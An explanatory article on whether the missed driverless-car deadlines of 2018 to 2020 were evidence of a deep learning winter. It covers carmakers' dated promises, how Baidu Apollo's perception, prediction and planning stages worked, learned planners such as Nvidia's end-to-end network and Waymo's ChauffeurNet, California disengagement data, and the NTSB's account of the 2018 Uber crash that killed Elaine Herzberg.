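# Self-driving car delays as evidence for a coming deep learning winter, 2018 to 2020

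## AI winters, deep learning and the promises made for driverless cars before 2018

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence, and interest in it, fall sharply after the field has disappointed expectations. Histories usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Between 2018 and 2020, a number of researchers, bloggers and journalists forecast a third, citing self-driving cars as their main evidence. Companies had publicly promised driverless taxis by dates that were now close, but the cars were not ready. The critics took this as a sign that deep learning, the method behind the AI boom, was less capable than its backers believed. They also drew on the history of the earlier winters. Their forecast raises the question of how much a delay in one application can show about a technology.

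### The two earlier winters

The first AI winter began with machine translation. During the Cold War, the United States government funded programs to translate between Russian and English. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* cites the linguist W. John Hutchins, who called the years from 1954 to 1966 "the decade of optimism". In 1966 a committee of seven scientists reported to the government that machine translation was slower, more expensive and less accurate than human translators. The government cancelled the funding, and work on the problem nearly stopped for more than a decade. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, to fund only work with a direct bearing on military efforts, which ended many exploratory projects, including AI projects. In 1973 James Lighthill reported on the field's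 lack of progress in Britain, and key British agencies cut their AI budgets. At about the same time, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, disillusioned American officials closed DARPA's speech-understanding programme, which had run across several institutes. The cuts also made companies sceptical of AI.

By the early 1980s AI funding had returned, much of it for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers then favoured. Many people thought these machines were the future of AI hardware. Then cheap desktop computers destroyed the market for them, government funders grew doubtful again, and the second AI winter began. Popular Science describes it as lasting into the mid-1990s, while *AI Winter Sets In* has it ending in the early 1990s.

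Neither episode is a clean precedent for the winter that the forecasters of 2018 had in mind. The 1966 report ended funding for machine translation, the application it had examined. The wider fall in funding required further decisions, including one in Congress based on military relevance rather than whether AI worked. Lisp machines lost out to cheaper computers. In both episodes, people who had paid for promised results were disappointed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former head of AI research at Facebook, said the winters came "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". Winters are also hard to measure because some research groups kept their grants by renaming their work, sometimes as "machine learning".

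### Deep learning and the ImageNet result

Machine learning, under that name rather than "AI", brought the funding back. In machine learning, a person supplies examples, such as thousands of photographs labelled "cat" or "no cat", instead of writing the rules as in a conventional program. An algorithm then adjusts the program until its answers fit the labels. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

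The building block is old and simple, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains. An artificial neuron takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with an adjustable threshold a₀, and passes the total through a function f that squeezes it into a fixed range:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + a₀)

Engineers had this unit by 1960. A network consists of layers of these units, each layer feeding the next, and stores everything it has learned in its weights. To set the weights, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer, carries the error backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers had worked out this procedure, called backpropagation, by the early 1980s.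 Kunihiko Fukushima described the convolutional network, which is used for images, in English in 1979. It can recognise a shape anywhere in a picture without having to learn it separately for each position.

For thirty years these ideas made slow progress with networks of two or three layers. Then in 2012 a much deeper network beat the other approaches by a large margin on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that research groups used to compare their vision programs. Brooks (2021), who has spent years deflating claims about AI, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that the result "shocked everyone" and completely changed both machine learning and computer vision.

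Deep learning gave carmakers hope that cars could drive themselves on city streets. Vehicles had been able to follow an open road since at least 1987, when Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people aboard who kept their hands off the controls. City streets are harder because the car has to tell a pedestrian from a post and a cyclist from a parked motorcycle, and rules for doing this are very hard to write by hand. Deep learning could learn such distinctions from examples, and a company with cars on the road could collect millions of them. The companies' announcements show the connection between deep learning and their plans for driverless cars. In 2016, when Ford set its date for a driverless car, it also announced the purchase of SAIPS, an Israeli firm with expertise in deep learning and image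 processing. Tesla's announcement of the same year, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, described a new "neural net" that would process the signals from the car's cameras, sonar and radar.

Deep learning cannot explain all of the optimism, though. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that driverless cars would be on the market by 2018, and Nissan's chief executive gave 2020 as a date in January 2013. The ImageNet result cannot have influenced either forecast much, because it came out shortly after Brin spoke and only a few months before the Nissan forecast.

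### What "self-driving" meant

A promise of a self-driving car means little unless it specifies where the car will drive and who takes over when it fails. The industry usually classifies automation on a scale from 0 to 5 set by SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* placed Tesla's 2016 Autopilot at this level. At Level 3, the car drives itself for stretches but may require the person to take back control. Ford decided to skip Level 3 because it found the handover between car and driver too troublesome.

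A Level 4 car does all of the driving within set limits, and must stay safe there even if a person ignores its request for help. A Level 5 car does the same without those limits. The terms were never used consistently. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) still described Level 4 as occasionally requiring human override, which sounds more like Level 3.

Forecasts of Level 4 cars are hard to compare mainly because a company may confine its cars to a mapped area (a "geofence"), certain hours, low speeds or dry weather. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, from March 2017, described the limits several executives expected. Ford's car would drive itself only in the parts of large cities where the company could make and update very detailed three-dimensional maps. John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected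 autonomous cars to provide most of Lyft's rides by 2021, but thought they would start out at low speeds and avoid some weather and some junctions. Lior Ron, whose company Otto built self-driving trucks for Uber, imagined a start on wide streets with few pedestrians, between one and five in the morning. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, defined a self-driving car as one that operates by itself under all conditions, and gave a range of 2032 to 2047. Her stricter definition explains part of the gap between her dates and the companies'.

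While companies were still testing the software, they put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when it failed. Brooks liked a joke going around at the time, that customers could tell their Uber was driverless because it had two people in the front seats instead of one. A true robotaxi carries paying passengers with no driver in the car.

### The dated promises

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made the boldest promises. In October 2014 Musk thought that in five or six years a person could get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at the destination, and that regulators would need another two or three years to approve it. Eleven months later Musk brought the date forward, predicting a fully autonomous Tesla by 2018 and approval within one to three years after that. In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it made now had the hardware for full self-driving, at what Musk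 called Level 5 (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). Buyers could order the full package for $8,000. Musk also promised that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, park itself and handle its own charging, all "without the need for a single touch" (quoted in Inverse). Musk repeated the promise at a TED talk in the spring of 2017, specifying November or December (BGR, *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself*).

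Having enough cameras and computing power for Level 5 does not make a car Level 5, and Musk said at the time that validating the software and getting approval would take longer. One drive across the country would not have shown Level 5 either, since the company could choose the route and Level 5 means driving on any road in any conditions.

Ford made a more modest and more precise promise in August 2016, when it announced a high-volume Level 4 car for 2021, without a steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing and ride-sharing fleets. Mark Fields, then its chief executive, expected private buyers to have to wait several more years. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprinted the press release, which also announced a stake in Velodyne, a maker of lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light), and plans for a test fleet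 of about 30 cars by the end of that year. Electrek thought the 2021 date was typical of the car industry but slow by the standards of Google and Tesla.

General Motors bought the start-up Cruise Automation in 2016 for more than $1 billion. On 30 November 2017 it told investors that it would launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019, and its president, Dan Ammann, said that each car might bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life (The Star, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*, 2017). GM's test cars in San Francisco, Detroit and Phoenix still had safety drivers, whom the company planned to remove at the launch. Ammann called safety the "deciding factor" for when that could happen, so the 2019 date was conditional. GM's shares fell 1.6 per cent that day (Vanian, *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019*,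 2017).

Brooks made the best-known collection of such dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) writes that he copied the predictions on a web page as of 27 March 2017 onto a slide for his talks. He has reprinted the slide in his yearly reviews. He counts twenty-one entries in one place and twenty in another. He does not name the page, but the slide fits Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a running list with a speaker, year and press source for each item. The entries below are the twenty-one that match. A dash means the speaker named no SAE level.

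| Who, and when | For when | What | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Keogh, Audi of America, 2017 | 2020 | An Audi that really drives itself | – |
| nuTonomy, 2016 | 2018; 2020 | Taxis in Singapore; then in ten cities | – |
| Delphi and Mobileye, 2016 | 2019 | A system for other makers' cars | 4 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | 2021 | Fleet cars without steering wheel or pedals | 4 |
| Johann Jungwirth, Volkswagen, 2016 | 2019 | First self-driving cars on sale, from any maker | – |
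| Richard Holman, GM, 2016 | 2020 or sooner | Self-driving cars on the road, as most of the industry expected | – |
| Harald Krüger, BMW, 2016 | 2021 | The self-driving electric iNext | – |
| Raj Nair, Ford, 2016 | 2020 | Autonomous vehicles on the market | 4 |
| Andrew Ng, Baidu, 2016 | 2019 | Large numbers on the road | – |
| Toyota, 2015 | 2020 | Autonomous driving on highways only | – |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | 2018; 2021 | A fully autonomous Tesla; its approval | – |
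| US transportation secretary, 2015 | 2025 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | – |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2015 | 2030 | A driverless Uber fleet | – |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2015 | 2020 | Fully autonomous cars, not necessarily Fords | – |
| Stefan Moser, Audi, 2014 | 2017 | An A8 with full autonomy | – |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2014 | 2023 | A car to sleep in, with approval | – |
| Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover, 2014 | 2024 | Fully autonomous cars | – |
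| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler, 2014 | 2025 | Cars that need no human intervention | – |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan, 2013 | 2020 | Cars for city traffic, without detailed 3D maps | – |
| Robert Hartwig, Insurance Information Institute, 2013 | 2028–2032 | Truly autonomous cars on US roads | – |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | 2020 | Driverless cars in showrooms | – |

Fifteen of the twenty-one predictions on Brooks's list were due, at least in part, by the end of 2021. Brooks attributes them to major executives, which is roughly right, but not all of them are promises. At least five are opinions about what the industry or the world would do, two of them from people outside the car business, and Toyota offered only highway driving. Only three specify a level of automation, so anyone scoring the list first has to decide what most of the speakers meant.

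### January 2018

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had by then gone furthest. On 19 October 2017 it began testing minivans with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. The vans stayed within a geofenced area, and *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reported that an employee still rode in the back. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that members of the public would soon ride in them and that the area would grow to include much of greater Phoenix, about 600 square miles (Korosec, 2017, *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*). The Drive's *Waymo Is Already Running Self-Driving Cars With No One Behind the Wheel* classed the vans as Level 4.

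GM asked the federal road-safety regulator to let it deploy a Chevrolet Bolt with no steering wheel or pedals. Existing rules blocked such a car for reasons that had little to do with software. For example, they required an airbag in the steering wheel. Korosec (2018) added in *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel* that GM would need to work with the states even if the regulator agreed. Fleet Maintenance's *GM seeks government approval to deploy driveless ride-share fleet in 2019* (2018) reported that the company envisioned a fleet of 2,500 such cars, and that the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, promised only to consider the petition carefully.

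Brooks had published his own predictions, with dates, on the first of that month, and most were more cautious than the companies'. He expected driverless services to begin in restricted places, and perhaps only at certain hours and in certain weather. He was not much impressed by demonstrations and proposed judging driverless taxis by whether their owners were making money from them.

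## How a self-driving car of 2018 worked, and which parts of it were learned

The cars that companies were testing in early 2018 ran a chain of separate programs, called the self-driving stack, rather than one large neural network. The stack turned sensor readings into steering and braking. Its three main stages were perception, which found the objects around the car; prediction, which estimated what those objects would do; and planning, which chose the car's path. Companies trained some of these programs on examples and wrote others by hand. How much of the stack was trained matters for the winter forecast, because a failure in hand-written code is poor evidence about deep learning.

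### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman starts to cross the road 50 metres ahead of the car. The car's response is easiest to follow in Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu published the platform's code.

Up to three kinds of sensor detect a person near the car. Lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, a few of which lie on the person's body. Radar measures how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching or receding. Cameras add colour and detail but perform badly when the light changes. Tesla relied mainly on eight cameras and did not use lidar, according to TechTalks' *Why deep learning won’t give us level 5 self-driving cars* (2020), while Waymo and Uber did.

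Detection comes next, and in 2018 it was the stage that relied most clearly on deep learning. *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Apollo does it. A convolutional network takes each camera image and outputs a box for each object, along with the object's type, size and orientation and a confidence score. Another network estimates how likely each point in the lidar cloud is to belong to a pedestrian, a car or something else. Ordinary code then groups the points into clusters and discards clusters with low scores.

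A single image gives the woman's position but not her speed or direction. To get those, Apollo links detections over time with two methods that mathematicians published in 1955 and 1960, and neither involves training a network. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each new detection with an object already on the software's list, so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A Kalman filter then updates the estimate of where she is and how she is moving. It extrapolates from the last estimate, compares the result with the new measurement, and corrects part of the difference:

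new estimate = extrapolation + K × (measurement − extrapolation)

In the simplest case, K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the sensor is more trustworthy than the extrapolation. The tracker can also use a pedestrian's history to estimate her position while a parked van hides her. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 lost her history each time its software reclassified her.

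The software must also determine whether she is on the road or the pavement. It uses a detailed map, made in advance, of road boundaries, lanes, crossings and traffic lights. Apollo uses satellite positioning to locate the car on the map to within centimetres, and can then locate the woman on it too. It also uses the map to remove buildings from the lidar data before the detection network runs. This part of the system was largely conventional software.

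Prediction estimates where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Apollo first sorts the objects around the car into those that need caution, normal ones and ones it can ignore. For a pedestrian, it then runs a recurrent network, a type suited to sequences, on her recent positions and those of the people near her. The network outputs the points she will probably pass through.

Prediction methods were changing in 2018. *Arguing Machines* (2017), a paper on human supervision of AI systems, said that in cars built from separate modules, deep learning "only plays a role for the initial scene interpretation step". In December 2018, Waymo's *Learning to Drive* described deep networks as extensively used for both perception and prediction. *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic system for retraining Baidu's predictors,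 built because a model from one geofenced area was hard to move to another with different traffic rules and walking habits.

Planning settles whether the car stops for her. Apollo's method, which Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, set out in detail, uses no neural network. It treats driving as a search for the cheapest path, and engineers define what counts as expensive:

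C_total = C_smooth + C_obs + C_guidance

C_smooth penalises sharp or sudden bends, C_guidance penalises straying from the centre of the lane, and C_obs penalises closeness to obstacles. C_obs is zero while the car keeps more than a set distance from the woman, grows as the gap narrows, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. The planner lays out rows of points covering at least the next eight seconds or 200 metres, joins them with curves and adds up the penalties for each curve. It then finds the chain of curves with the lowest total penalty by dynamic programming, a standard method that avoids trying every chain. A second optimisation smooths the result.

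The planner sets the speed separately. It uses a graph with time on one axis and distance along the path on the other, and blocks out the region where the woman's predicted path overlaps the car's. The speed curve has to avoid that region. If it passes below, the car waits for her, and if it passes above, the car goes first. Traffic rules are hard constraints, so the planner rejects any plan that breaks them, however well it scores otherwise. By 16 May 2018 Baidu had tested this planner for 3,380 hours and about 68,000 kilometres in city driving.

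Finally, a controller converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Control engineers had understood this problem well for years and mostly solved it with classical methods. By August 2018, however, Baidu was generating its controller's calibration table from recordings of human driving, according to Packt's *Baidu Apollo autonomous driving vehicles gets machine learning based auto-calibration system*. This is machine learning in a broad sense, but a calibration table is much simpler than a deep network.

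### The networks in Baidu's code

Peng and colleagues studied how the learned and hand-written parts of such a system fit together by searching the code of Apollo 5.0, which was released after 2018, for files containing trained models. They found 28 models, all in perception and prediction, in a system of 621,324 lines of code.

| Task | Trained models | Some of the hand-written code around them |
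|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 4 | The map supplies the light's expected position; a colour needs a probability above 0.5 to count |
| Lane markings | 4 | One detector's results need a confidence of 0.95 |
| Obstacles | 9 | Code merges camera, lidar and radar results and removes clusters of fewer than three points |
| Paths of other road users | 11 | Code picks a model by type of road user and by situation, such as a junction |

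The pedestrian network has four parts but counts as one of the 28 models. No car runs all 28 at once. Four are alternative camera detectors, and a developer picks one in a settings file. Others are for lidar units with different numbers of laser beams.

The hand-written code can also correct the networks. If the traffic-light network fails to identify a colour, a tracker can fill in the light's colour from a moment earlier, and it applies the rule that a yellow light does not turn green next. Other code throws out impossible results, such as a box with a negative area. These checks keep many of the networks' mistakes from reaching the planner, but a badly chosen threshold can discard a correct detection. A tester who sees the car miss a pedestrian cannot tell from the outside whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or the code discarded the detection.

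Counting models or lines of code only crudely measures how much the car depends on deep learning. Peng and colleagues also replayed about ten seconds of recorded driving and logged which blocks of code ran. In perception and prediction, 35.5 per cent of the blocks ran at least once, compared with 3.5 per cent in the rest of the system. The code around the networks was clearly active, but a single short replay cannot show which parts mattered most. The study better supports a narrower claim, that even after 2018 the planner in one of the best-documented systems contained no trained model.

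### Replacing the hand-written parts

Engineers had tried to do without separate stages since at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a vehicle with a small neural network. In this approach, called end-to-end learning, one learned system turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues revived it at the chipmaker Nvidia with far more data and computing power, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

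They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. They then trained a nine-layer network, with about 250,000 adjustable parameters, to turn the image from one forward-facing camera into a steering command. Training minimised the squared difference between the network's command and the human's. Careful drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. To supply more, the team added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, and images that had been artificially shifted and rotated. They paired each added image with a command that would return the car to its position within two seconds.

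The network's early layers learned to respond to the outlines of roads, although nobody had labelled road edges in its training data. On a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time. It also steered for 10 miles on a divided highway without a human taking over.

The 98 per cent figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another. In their simulations, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human takeover as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, and at that rate 98 per cent autonomy means a takeover every five minutes. The network was a striking demonstration of lane-following, but a company could not have replaced its stack with it. It controlled only the steering, so it could not have braked for the woman on the crossing.

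Waymo tried a less radical approach. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) kept the ordinary perception system and controller and replaced only the planner between them with a learned one. The learned planner received simple overhead pictures of an 80 by 80 metre area, showing the lanes, traffic lights, speed limit, route and other road users, which were drawn as boxes. It produced ten points for the car to drive through, 0.2 seconds apart.

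The training data came from about 60 days of continuous expert driving, which the paper puts at 30 million examples in one place and 26 million in another. The obvious way to train on it was imitation, which rewards the network for matching what the expert did next. This worked for stop signs, red lights and following a lane, but failed when the car had to do something less routine. In simulation, a planner trained this way often hit a car parked at the side of the road or got stuck behind it.

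One of the two causes Bansal and colleagues identified was a shortcut in the data. A driver who is already slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so a network can score well by continuing the car's recent motion without responding to the stop sign. On the road, that motion comes from the network's own driving, so a network that relies on the shortcut never starts to brake. To block the shortcut, the team hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

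The other cause was drift. A small steering error puts the car slightly outside the situations the expert met. The network has no examples to guide it there, so it makes a larger error, and the errors build up. More recordings of good driving do not solve this, because good drivers avoid the positions from which the network needs to recover. The team therefore created examples of bad driving from recorded paths. They moved the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre and turned the car by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which gave the network artificial crashes to learn from.

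They also changed what training rewarded. The new measure of error had two parts:

L = w_imit × (departures from the expert) + w_env × (collisions, leaving the road and similar faults)

The team set w_imit to zero for a random half of the examples, so that only the penalties for bad driving counted in those examples. The final version, trained this way, collided in 10 per cent of 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, while all the earlier versions collided in about half. In another 20 tests, the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend. The final version always recovered, while the version trained only to imitate never did. The final version did worse behind a slow car, where in two extreme cases it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

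Progress was also hard to measure, because a planner that fit recorded data better could still drive worse. On 10,000 recorded examples, the planner trained only to imitate matched the expert's path more closely than the final version did, but drove much worse.

ChauffeurNet later drove a minivan around Waymo's private test track, where it handled bends, stop signs and turns. It could not yet manage U-turns or cul-de-sacs, and its short view ahead limited merging at junctions. Bansal and colleagues judged it "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches", the conventional method. They thought it would need practice in rare and difficult situations, perhaps through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* later reported that adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the hardest scenarios by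 over 38 per cent.

### Tesla, and what the companies did not publish

Tesla argued most openly for learning more of the stack. Andrej Karpathy, its senior director of AI, called ordinary code "Software 1.0" and neural networks "Software 2.0". Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) explains that people program in Software 2.0 by choosing and labelling examples. At Tesla, one group designed the networks and another assembled the labelled images, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot (Video)* (2018).

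Stop signs, for example, come in many shapes and positions, and branches or people can hide them. Tesla used its customers' cars to collect images of likely stop signs, then trained the network on about 10,000 of them. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020), an enthusiastic account of a talk Karpathy gave that February, also quotes him as calling the boundary between the software's two code bases "fluid", with the networks taking over more and more of the hand-written part.

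Karpathy's account confirms that the hand-written part still existed in 2020, but not how large it was. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch* reports from another of his talks that a full build of Autopilot involved 48 networks, which made 1,000 distinct predictions and took 70,000 hours of processor time to train. Even with networks on that scale, the planner could still have been written entirely by hand.

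Other companies revealed less. Waymo described the planner in its cars as using "a combination of machine learning and explicit reasoning", without giving proportions. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) calls the industry "tight-lipped" and bases its own description partly on experience and conversations. It describes the part of a typical planner that chose manoeuvres as "a highly engineered *expert system*", a large body of hand-written rules of the kind popular in AI during the 1980s. The paper came from the British start-up Wayve, which was developing a learned alternative and so had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the rules. But Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* also contrasts its new planner with "the old rule-based approach", and Baidu's code is consistent with both accounts. Planning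 in 2018 was therefore probably mostly hand-written, though nobody outside the companies can put a percentage on it or say how far Uber and GM's Cruise differed from Baidu.

### Which part was holding the cars back

A missed launch date counts against deep learning only if the learned parts of the car's system helped cause the delay. The best public evidence comes from California, which required companies to report every disengagement during testing. A disengagement occurs when the software hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes over. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues collected 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016 and classified their causes by keywords in the companies' descriptions. They attributed 64 per cent to machine learning, about 44 points of it to perception and 20 to planning and control. Most of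 the rest were faults in the computing system, such as frozen software or a failed sensor.

The headline figure makes the case against deep learning look stronger than it is. Banerjee and colleagues counted planning faults as machine-learning faults, while acknowledging that manufacturers "have not disclosed the architectures" of their cars. If the planners were mostly hand-written, the share attributed to machine learning falls from 64 per cent to about 44 per cent. The perception category is also broad and includes bad weather, construction zones and the behaviour of cyclists. The breakdown by company omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together reported more than 60 per cent of all disengagements.

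Even so, deep learning may have caused many of the disengagements. At Waymo, which drove over 90 per cent of the miles, perception accounted for 53 per cent of disengagements and planning for only 10 per cent. Perception was the stage in which companies used neural networks most. If these categories are even roughly right, hand-written rules were not the main reason Waymo's safety drivers had to take over in those years.

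In 2021, Hawke and colleagues instead thought that modern perception was "extremely good" and that the remaining obstacles lay in prediction and planning. They cited the industry's growing output of research on prediction since 2018, which shows where companies were putting effort but not how often each stage failed. Both accounts may be right for their own dates, since perception had several years to improve between them. Neither settles which stage was the bottleneck in 2018, and a delay to the whole car cannot settle it either.

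Planning was hand-written partly because learned planners were not good enough in 2018, which is evidence in the sceptics' favour. Waymo had the data, the computing power and one of the best-known researchers in the field, yet its learned planner, ChauffeurNet, still fell short of the conventional kind. Waymo described two open problems: some situations were too rare to supply many examples, and it was hard to learn why a driver acted from recordings of what the driver did. Sceptics could have made a better argument from ChauffeurNet than from a missed robotaxi deadline, because the experiment tested the learned part directly. However, it tested only imitation learning from 60 days of driving, so it would have supported a much smaller claim than that deep learning as a whole had stalled.

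## The Uber crash of March 2018 and what the investigation found

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators published what the car's software did in the six seconds before impact. This record helps show which stage of the stack failed, which disengagement counts rarely do.

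The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had never examined a fatal crash of a self-driving test vehicle. In May 2018 it released a four-page preliminary report, which did not establish a probable cause (Fortune, 2018). The board adopted its final report in November 2019. By then, critics of deep learning had used the crash as evidence.

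### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar and cameras. It had been driving itself around a mapped test route for 19 minutes, with one safety driver on board. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h) as Herzberg crossed from the left, away from any crosswalk. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view.

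Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on the object's type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object of unknown type, labelled "other", had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

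| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her, as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Tracking history lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label unchanged, so history counts |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | History lost at each change |
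| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | History lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label unchanged |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | History lost; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | History lost; too late to steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
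| 0.02 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software switched between two wrong predictions. Just after a label changed, it had no record of her movement and predicted she would stay where she was. When the label lasted a little longer, it predicted she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the Volvo's path, so the software did not brake for her.

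When the software finally recognised an emergency, its rules prevented it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver time to act. After that, it would brake hard only if braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

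The limits on braking probably made more difference than the one-second delay. The software could increase deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the software had started braking at once, within its limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph.

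Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

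The safety driver was the last safeguard. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

### Sorting the causes

Perception failed first. The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. This failure is the most relevant to deep learning, although the NTSB did not describe how Uber built its classifier. Other companies used neural networks for this task in 2018, so Uber probably did too.

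The best-known finding, stated in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, is that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it consistently classified them as pedestrians and measured their speed. It could not do this for Herzberg because it kept changing her classification. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its training prepared safety drivers for jaywalkers.

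The rules about goals and tracking history look like hand-written logic, though the NTSB did not say how Uber had implemented them. They turned a classification error into a prediction error. A Kalman filter can estimate an object's speed without knowing what the object is, so the software could have kept tracking Herzberg while her classification changed. Either a better classifier or a rule that kept her tracking history when the classification changed would have helped.

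Uber's engineers made the design decisions to limit braking, add the delay and disable Volvo's system, but weak perception was a reason for some of them. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that did not exist and brake or swerve violently. If the software had been better at telling real hazards from false ones, Uber would have had less reason to delay its response.

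Uber also supervised its tests badly. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The remaining safety driver had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. While the car was moving on public roads on the night of the crash, the driver spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. People monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails, so a car that drives well most of the time can make its safety driver less useful.

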